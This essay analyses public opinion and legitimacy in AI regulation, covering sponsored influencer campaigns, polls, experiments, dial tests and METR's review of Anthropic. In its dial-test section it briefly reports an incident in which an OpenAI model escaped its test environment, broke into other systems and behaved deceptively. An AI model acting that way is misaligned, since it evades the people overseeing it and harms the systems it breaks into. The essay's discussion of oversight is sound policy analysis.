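In late 2025, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state AI rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). WIRED later found that the nonprofit was also paying social media influencers. The first phase used lifestyle creators to promote American AI and innovation. The next focused on China, and marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video.

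IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED's finding that influencers were encouraged to talk about the risks that Chinese progress posed to American jobs, data privacy and national security. This message gives viewers another reason to dislike restrictions by suggesting that a foreign rival will benefit from them. It isn't quite an anti-control message, because it doesn't claim that American regulators want power for themselves. The two messages can support each other, but evidence of a campaign about China doesn't show that someone paid for every complaint about control.

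Creators are useful messengers because their followers already like and trust them. If Druckman's experiments apply here, viewers may accept a creator's view of what matters about AI when they would ignore it from a venture capitalist. Hiding the sponsor gives viewers less reason to suspect a motive. Viewers of at least one lifestyle influencer's video had no obvious way to tell that Build American AI had sponsored it.

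Supporters of stricter rules also pay creators. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, started a programme to fund people making videos and other online content about those risks. Such funding deserves the same questions about disclosure and editorial control. Viewers have more information to judge a creator who receives a grant, names the donor and chooses her own argument than one who follows a sponsor's instructions without disclosing the sponsor.

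Payment also doesn't reveal what someone believes. Philip Morris found smokers who really disliked smoking bans, and some of the programmers who agree with the open-weights letter would gain nothing from Nvidia's chip sales. It helps to ask whether people held the view before an organisation approached them, and whether they keep expressing it without payment or when doing so goes against their interests. Thierer looks sincere by that test. A lifestyle creator who first discusses China's AI industry in a sponsored video gives little evidence either way.

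### Why some messages travel further

Angry moral language may help a message spread even if nobody pays for it. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets, after accounting for factors such as the writer's number of followers.

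The increases compound. If an otherwise similar tweet would get 100 retweets, one with three more moral-emotional words would get about 173 (100 × 1.2³). But Brady and colleagues didn't assign the words at random, so an outrageous event might have prompted both the words and the retweets.

Attempts to repeat the finding gave more mixed results. In 2021, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested it on several Twitter datasets and found that the result varied a great deal. In their tests, the model did no better than a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Jay Van Bavel then pooled 27 studies and estimated an average increase of about 13% per word. At that rate, three extra words would bring the hypothetical tweet to about 144 retweets. An average effect probably exists, but it is smaller than the original estimate and too unreliable to predict how one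 message about AI will do.

Opponents of oversight have no special advantage under these findings, because supporters also use moral and emotional language. Accusations that Anthropic is greedy use it, and so does Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". A careful explanation of an audit threshold is at a disadvantage against both. Brady and colleagues also found that moral-emotional messages spread more within liberal and conservative groups than between them, so a post may collect thousands of shares from people who already agreed with it.

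A large audience may not change its mind, so counts of views, shares or dollars can't establish that a message has persuaded people. In a 2023 study, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts those users could have seen from Russia's covert campaign during the 2016 election. About 70% of the exposure was concentrated among 1% of the users, who were mostly strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They studied only one platform and one foreign campaign, so trusted creators talking about an unfamiliar policy could be more persuasive.

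## What polls and experiments show about support for AI oversight

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more. If each poll had about 1,000 participants, chance alone could produce a difference of around four points, so the rise is probably real but small.

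Navigator is a progressive polling project, but pollsters without that leaning get similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, which randomly selects people for its panel instead of letting them sign up. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The interviews took place the week OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, so alarming news may have raised the 64% figure.

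The news of 2026 can't explain most of the support, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. In that survey, 65% of respondents already said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much.

The share of people who saw AI as a priority changed more. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator's respondents named AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026, 21% did, about the same share as named crime or taxes but far below the 61% who named the cost of living.

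British support looks even higher. In a YouGov survey from December 2025, reported in *What the UK public thinks about AI*, 85% favoured stronger laws and 10% favoured relying on voluntary guidelines. The report presents this as a continued rise from 62% in 2023 and 72% in 2024–25. The earlier figures come from another survey with different questions, so wording may explain part of the latest increase.

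### Support when the question includes an objection

Most of these questions let people favour regulation without hearing anything against it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tried to be more demanding. The institute, which favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, just before the government cut off public access to Fable. It made them choose between approaches:

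- 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards, and 8% chose no regulation.
- 66% chose the standards, and 21% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI.
- 63% chose the ban, and 17% chose no regulation.

The 78% is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because the question's wording favored regulation. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that this question gave no argument for leaving AI unregulated. Voters read that the standards would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the other option said only that users, rather than producers, would be responsible for anything illegal.

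Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. The questions that mentioned government power are the most useful for judging an anti-control message. The table includes three of the eight questions and two on related proposals.

| Proposal | Objection in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to test powerful systems before release | Slower innovation, too much government control over AI | 71% | 13% |
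| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control over which products reach the public | 65% | 19% |
| Put the federal AI testing centre into law | Bureaucracy, too much government influence over the industry | 64% | 17% |
| Government experts test models before release | Too much government influence over private companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |
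| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence over American companies, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

All five proposals kept a majority, so a brief mention of government control doesn't turn most people against oversight. But no comparison group read the proposals without the objections, so we can't tell how many points the objections lowered support. The objections were also mild. Each was a single sentence that came after one in favour and combined the complaint about power with one about speed or red tape, and none included an accusation of lying.

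One difference in the table suggests that people care who does the testing. Support among Democrats was 72% when companies would have to test their own systems and 56% when government experts would do it. Among Republicans, the drop was smaller, from 72% to 65%. Democrats may have been warier because the government was the Trump administration. However, the two questions also differed in other ways.

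The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented the complaint about officials more fully. In its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered voters considered whether AI that makes decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical coverage should have to pass a test before anyone uses it. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against. The last argument against it, which is close to the censorship version of the anti-control frame, was that it would give federal bureaucrats excessive power and let them insert their own bias or make AI favour liberal or conservative values.

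More voters found this complaint convincing (66%) than any of the other four opposing arguments (49% to 59%). Even so, 80.5% of all the voters then favoured the proposed tests, so at least 46% must have both found the complaint convincing and supported the tests. The voters had read the complaint immediately before giving their final view, which should have increased its influence.

These voters seem to have worried about official bias but decided that the benefits outweighed it. Every argument in favour convinced more than 80% of them. The programme measured support only at the end, though, so its results can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's view, and few people ordinarily read ten balanced arguments before making up their minds.

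When the Program for Public Consultation repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in 2025, 79% favoured the tests (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing.

Both the institute and the 2025 survey used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questions online, often for small rewards. Some answer without reading the questions, and some are unusually interested in giving opinions. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. Its results still deserve less confidence than AP-NORC's, especially where only a few points separate two answers.

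### Safety against China

Another popular argument against strict AI rules is that China will win if America slows down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this a central argument for light regulation in the United States and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice to beat China by innovating faster rather than by copying European rules.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. In an earlier survey, in March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, though voters also wanted America to keep its lead.

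Support for regulation may have weakened somewhat among Republicans. In 2025, a majority in every party group chose stricter rules. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The 2026 question named China as the possible winner, which could explain the difference even if Republicans' views did not change.

The poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) is weaker evidence. More respondents supported AI guardrails than said leading China in technology was important, but they didn't have to choose between the two. In addition, the poll's sponsor was a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI.

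Fear of China can strengthen support for AI restrictions as well as weaken it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% preferred keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, while 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. Export controls had 64% support. So a politician who keeps invoking China to argue against testing may also be making the case for controls on chips and models.

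An agreement that binds both the United States and China would address the worry about China more fully than a national law, but Americans are divided on working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted America to act alone. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Republicans were more supportive when the institute asked about shared standards, with 49% in favour and 33% against, perhaps because the question explained what the standards were for.

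### Choosing between packages of rules

A conjoint experiment has participants choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, to show which features matter to them. Asking about one policy at a time doesn't show this. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US.

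Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each of the eight possible proposals aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg combined these features at random, so they could isolate the effect of each one by averaging over the other two.

Participants chose a proposal about 56% of the time when it aimed at safety and about 44% of the time when it aimed at innovation, a 12-point difference. These figures understate how strongly they preferred safety, because both proposals in some pairs had the same aim. If each proposal's features were randomized independently, that would be true of half the pairs, and participants would have chosen the safety proposal about 62% of the time when the two aims differed.

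Whether the government or companies were in charge made only about 3 points' difference. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred the government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people in the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference.

Participants preferred, by 3 points, proposals that put the government in charge. If most people saw government control of AI as the main danger, they would presumably have avoided these proposals, but the preference is too small to show a firm commitment to government authority. Participants seem to have cared much more about the aim of the rules than about who would enforce them, so a campaign could make the choice of enforcer matter more.

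Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly participants agreed that AI requires regulation. Neither trust in government nor political ideology made a significant difference to their answers, which suggests that people can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it.

The experiment covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not frontier models. Participants did not hear critics attack the proposals. The survey label "government" is also less provocative than a named president or agency.

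### Warnings, incidents and specific rules

Companies and campaigners often use dial tests to refine a message. Participants turn a dial to show how they feel while they listen to a recording or watch a video, so researchers can see which sentences they like or dislike. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

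The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face hack, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, broke into other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed plausible to conservatives too.

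Suspicion of motives, as in Fein's experiments, could explain why the executives failed. An incident is harder to dismiss that way because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. But the comparison is imperfect, because Engagious made other changes between the rounds, including an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. Focus groups are also too small to estimate how many voters would react the same way.

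Conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly, and they preferred particular measures to "more regulation". These measures included having the Department of Energy test AI systems, making companies report worrying incidents and requiring a way to shut a system down in a crisis. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the measures competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Participants supported the measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe.

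The British dial tests had a similar result with a much larger sample. One recording proposed giving an independent regulator legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The survey sorted people into six groups by their attitudes to AI, from enthusiasts to people who barely use it. When the recording reached the proposal, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in every group and finished at about 72 out of 100.

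A specific rule may be more popular than "more regulation" because it shows what officials could do and, by implication, what they couldn't. The general phrase leaves suspicious people to imagine the rest. But a specific rule also gives opponents a definite target, and neither study included criticism of the details.

Engagious tested an opposing script that promised great improvements in health, food production and the economy, but participants didn't believe many of the promises. The script praised AI rather than accusing regulators of seizing power, so its failure doesn't show that an anti-control message would also fail.

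### Billionaires as the controllers

*What the UK public thinks about AI* recommends that supporters of oversight name technology owners as the people with too much power. In one question, 63.5% of respondents wanted to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1% preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth.

| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
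|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

The Greens are on the left and Reform UK is on the populist right, so a message that wins a majority of both parties' supporters is unusual. The report's other findings make the result plausible. For example, 68% of Britons expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, and a retired man in one focus group complained that "the 1% control the 99%".

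But neither answer, as the report words it, mentions AI or regulation. The question shows that Green and Reform voters share a dislike of billionaires' power, but not that describing an AI law as a restraint on billionaires would win it extra support. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same law to one group as a restraint on billionaires and to another as, say, consumer protection.

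The alliance could also break once a campaign named specific billionaires, because someone who wants to rein in billionaires in general may defend one he admires. For example, 44% of Reform voters viewed Elon Musk favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters.

Evidence from the United States suggests that hostility to powerful AI owners appeals to more people than hostility to red tape. Voters surveyed for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) rated quotations without knowing who had said them. When Senator Josh Hawley was quoted as saying that AI is working to "install a rich and powerful elite", 44% agreed. When David Sacks was quoted calling for clearing away red tape to help American companies win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

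Hiding the speakers' names kept party loyalty from deciding the answers. The quotations still differ in many ways besides whom the speakers blame, and Hawley attacks AI itself in his rather than proposing a rule. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns to keep states free to regulate AI, though they say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible.

### What researchers have tested at random

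A few researchers have assigned messages about AI at random, which makes it possible to tell whether the messages changed opinions.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. One group read nothing. Two read that AI saves energy and helps protect the environment, and two read that it uses enormous amounts of electricity. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100.

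Average support for regulation was about 42 among people who had read nothing. The positive messages lowered it by about 4 points, and the negative messages raised it by about 5. The effect of the positive messages narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. The journalist's positive text alone lowered support by 6 points, and that effect passed the test. Positive messages about AI therefore probably reduce support for regulation, but only slightly, and average support stayed well above zero.

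The messages changed beliefs much more than policy preferences. Positive messages raised people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by 21 points and negative ones lowered them by 29, about five times the effects on support for regulation, which was measured on a scale of the same length. Many participants must have had reasons to regulate AI companies that the messages didn't affect. It hardly mattered whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. The source mattered more in Druckman's experiments, but those included Jerry Springer, who is more widely distrusted than either.

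According to *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than a comparison group to support stopping AI development altogether and to put safety before innovation. In one comparison group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already favoured a ban.

Toscano and Stone tested reactions to candidates rather than messages. Each participant considered a Democrat or a Republican with one randomly chosen position on AI, and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters responded well to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in the six states the survey examined most closely were more hostile. People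 are poor at predicting their own votes, so the direction of these reactions is more informative than their size.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the capture charge or the hoarding charge lowers support for oversight.

The closest evidence comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a report on a June survey of 1,690 adults. In the survey, 43% said regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment had 89% support, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. The survey took place about a week after the government cut off access to Fable and Mythos.

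Many people thus already suspect that companies write rules for themselves, and support for oversight by somebody else is still overwhelming. Accusing companies of this may do little further damage to support for a rule that outsiders write and enforce, but it could do much more to support for a bill that voters knew an AI company had drafted. The figures are consistent with both guesses but can't confirm either.

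A proper test would need about 1,400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 65%. Each group alone would be larger than the AI Policy Institute's entire sample. Researchers should also measure legitimacy and account for the fact that many people have already heard these charges.

### Whose government is it?

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to several of the AI Policy Institute's survey questions. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported an off switch for powerful systems. But the institute's figures also show a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation. The institute nevertheless calls party differences over AI "negligible" and says the widest gap in its survey was 11 points, on export controls.

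Other surveys show larger gaps on some questions and reversed ones on others.

| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making AI should pass a government test | February 2024 | 88% | 76% |
| Decision-making AI should pass a government test | July–August 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Government experts should test advanced models | June 2026 | 56% | 65% |
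| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| There should be more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% |

Between the Program for Public Consultation's two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Support for government tests fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans, so overall support hardly changed. Support for auditing AI already in use shifted the same way, falling from 82% to 78% among Democrats and rising from 74% to 82% among Republicans. People may be more comfortable with government power over AI when their own party holds it. That would also explain why Democrats complain more that the government has done too little but were less keen on its experts testing models.

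This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the 2024 survey covered registered voters, the 2025 survey covered all adults, and the researchers used different panels. The 9-point gap on government testing in the institute's June result could also be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Given its stated margin of error of 4.2 points for the full sample, two groups of that size could differ by about 10 points by chance alone.

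So far AI divides Americans less than most political issues do. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party.

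Such agreement may not last. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied early AI laws in American states, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws passed from 2019 to 2022. They identify four factors that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Early laws often passed with votes from both parties because AI had no settled place in politics and legislators listened to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, and measures became stricter.

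An anti-control message could speed up that process by linking AI to the argument about the size of government, on which most Republicans already have a position. A message about billionaires could link it to an argument that Democrats prefer. Neither had fully happened by late September. Days after Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too quickly.

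Most people have had little reason to defend an opinion on AI oversight. Only a fifth of the public counts AI among its top five issues, so many people who favour oversight have probably never had to weigh it against something they care about more. Opinions like these were the easiest to change in Lecheler's experiments. If AI keeps rising on the public's list of concerns, a single persuasive message may sway fewer voters, but politicians will have more reason to tell their supporters which side to take.

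## What makes oversight legitimate to the public

*What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that 80% of British adults surveyed distrusted their government's ability to control AI, and 48% of all respondents said they didn't trust the government on AI at all. Since 85% wanted stronger laws on AI, at least 65% must have wanted those laws while distrusting the institution that would write them.

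People can want the government to oversee AI and still think it does the job badly. Focus group members thought the government could act but was too close to the industry. One NHS clinician said Labour's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". A policy researcher in another conversation said that giving up on the rules "would be surrender". She reasoned that only a government can make rules, so people have to demand a better government.

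Distrust of government may still reduce support for oversight. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American survey. People with more trust in government were more likely to favour AI regulation, while people with more trust in AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link with trust in government, but they asked only whether AI requires regulation, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing development and banning some systems. Trust may matter more when a question implies drastic government action.

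### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known account of why people accept an authority's decisions. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and questioned about half of them again a year later. The belief that the police and courts deserved obedience explained who obeyed the law better than fear of getting caught did. That belief depended more on whether the authorities had treated people fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

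Tyler considers treatment fair when people can give their side of the story and the authority applies its rules neutrally, treats them with respect and seems to have honest motives. Anti-control messages about AI attack these points almost one by one. Critics of the June export controls, for example, complained that decisions were made in secret, that some companies were favoured and that the president held a grudge.

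Experiments give more direct evidence than interviews that fair treatment causes people to accept authority, since interviewees who already like the police may remember them as fairer. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students do a task for which someone else set the target. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the procedure fairest. Those who gave it afterwards, when it could change nothing, still thought the procedure fairer than those who weren't asked did. People seem to value a hearing for its own sake, so an authority can gain unearned approval by holding a sham consultation.

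Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle's team had police follow a script at a randomly chosen half of 60 roadside breath-test operations. The script explained the tests and invited drivers' views. Drivers at those operations thought better of the police than drivers at the others did, though only about one in eight returned the questionnaire. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' opinions of the police didn't improve and on some measures got worse.

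Peter Esaiasson and colleagues posed a larger challenge to Tyler in 2019. Across many experiments, they found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended much more on whether they liked the outcome than on the procedure. This suggests that a fair hearing would do little to help a programmer accept losing a model she relied on. It might do more for the majority, who have no strong opinion about the model and mainly want to know that nobody rigged the decision.

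### Participation and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two ways a government can earn legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions, directly or through representatives, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. An agency of skilled but unelected engineers might have plenty of output legitimacy and little input legitimacy.

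Benjamin Olken tested the value of participation in 49 Indonesian villages choosing local projects, such as roads or wells. He randomly assigned some villages to hold a vote and others to decide in meetings, which local elites usually dominated. The votes hardly changed which projects the villages chose. But people in the villages that voted were much more satisfied with the chosen project and more willing to contribute to it.

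Stockholm's congestion charge is a good example of legitimacy from results. In January 2006, the city began a seven-month trial of charging drivers who crossed into or out of the centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Only around a third of residents supported the charge shortly before the trial, but just over half of the city's voters backed it in a referendum that September. Drivers could see the emptier streets, much as Irish smokers could see that pubs survived the smoking ban. But Stockholm's voters also knew they would have the final say, so both of Scharpf's sources of legitimacy may have contributed. Most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes rejected the charge, which suggests that participation reassures people less when their side can be outvoted.

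Nobody can see a catastrophe that an AI rule prevented, so a regulator would have to publish smaller successes, such as flaws that testers found and a developer fixed before release. Until it has published many of these, it will have to rely more than Stockholm did on people believing that it decides fairly.

### Whom people trust with AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. The question referred to oversight by "a responsible entity", so respondents could picture an overseer they approved of.

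The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. More people chose "none of the above" than any other answer.

Sargent and colleagues treat that answer mostly as a lack of opinion. Their statistical analysis gives this some support, because people who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to pick one of the named options. But some respondents surely meant that they trusted none of them, and the survey had no separate "don't know" option to distinguish them from people without an opinion. The wording is also a problem because a person might trust the government to inspect an AI system but be horrified at the idea of it operating one.

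Among those who chose an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. People who thought monitoring was important leaned towards the multinational one. The estimated odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 2.3 times as high for people who rated the importance of monitoring at ten as for those who rated it at six. The odds were about 1.6 times as high for the US government and about a third lower for private firms. Partnerships may appeal because their members can watch each other.

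RAND's list left out the option that did best in a later poll. In October 2026, Navigator Research let Americans pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, like the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the UN | 21% |
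| None of those listed | 17% |

Even with three choices, fewer than half picked the independent experts. That option also had an advantage over the others because the experts were hypothetical. Real experts need somebody to appoint them, pay them and give them power over a company, and whoever does that is open to the same suspicions as before.

Other voters want a say themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned the poll, and offering a choice between the public and billionaires favours the public. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, so many of them might not take part in decisions about AI even if they could.

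### Features that answer particular charges

Nobody can design an institution that every voter trusts. Lawmakers can address specific complaints through provisions in the law, though any of these provisions can fail.

| Complaint | Feature | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Companies mark their own homework | Independent evaluators | The company chooses them or controls what they see |
| Officials decide in secret | Published reasons | The reasons are too vague to check |
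| The rules crush startups | Exemptions for small developers | A small developer builds a dangerous model |
| Nobody can challenge a decision | Appeal | Only rich companies can afford it |
| Temporary powers become permanent | Expiry dates | Lawmakers renew them out of habit |
| An elite decides for everyone | Public participation | Officials ignore the result |

Unusually good evidence on independent evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which the auditor was drawn by lot, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory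 met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Anthropic's leaked bill would have let auditors certify themselves and developers pay them, which is closer to Gujarat's original system.

A regulator can explain its decisions publicly without making them in open meetings. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) gave people descriptions of decisions in schools and found that they usually considered a closed meeting followed by careful reasons as acceptable as an open meeting. This is useful for AI oversight because an open hearing about a software flaw could help criminals. A regulator that suspended a model could describe the type of danger, the tests it ran and what the developer must change, while withholding details that would help someone cause harm.

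Exemptions address the charge of regulatory capture only if they depend on the model's danger as well as the company's size. A threshold based on revenue would exempt a startup with a dangerous model and burden a rich company with a harmless one. The computing threshold in the July FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem, though training methods that need less computing could let a dangerous model fall below it.

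It matters who may appeal. If only the developer can go to court, a hospital that depended on a suspended model has to rely on the developer to appeal, and their interests may differ. Speed matters too, since winning an appeal after a year does little good when models go out of date in months.

Stockholm's trial shows how an expiry date can reassure people, because residents knew the charge would stop on July 31 whatever happened. But legislators can extend a power or make it permanent, as Congress did with the Patriot Act. It set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and kept extending the other two until it let them lapse in 2020. An expiry date protects people better if renewal requires new evidence that the power is still necessary.

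Public participation needs protection from fake comments like those that flooded the FCC during its net neutrality proceeding. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery and hear from witnesses on several sides, is much harder to flood. It is better suited to questions of value, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, than to technical questions, such as whether a safeguard works. Officials should also say beforehand what they will do with the assembly's advice, because asking for recommendations and then setting them aside confirms the suspicion that the decision had already been made.

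### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to be the kind of independent expert that Navigator's respondents preferred. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held around fifteen interviews and saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

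Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company lets independent evaluators see it and asks them to publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the business they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR's access to the private report produced a finding that outsiders couldn't have reached without it. Anthropic had said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report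 that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On November 5, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

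An evaluator that merely flattered its host wouldn't have written that. METR (2026) had also written in May that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, though companies supply access and free use of their models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

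However, readers can't check the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered material including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as also protecting commercially sensitive details.

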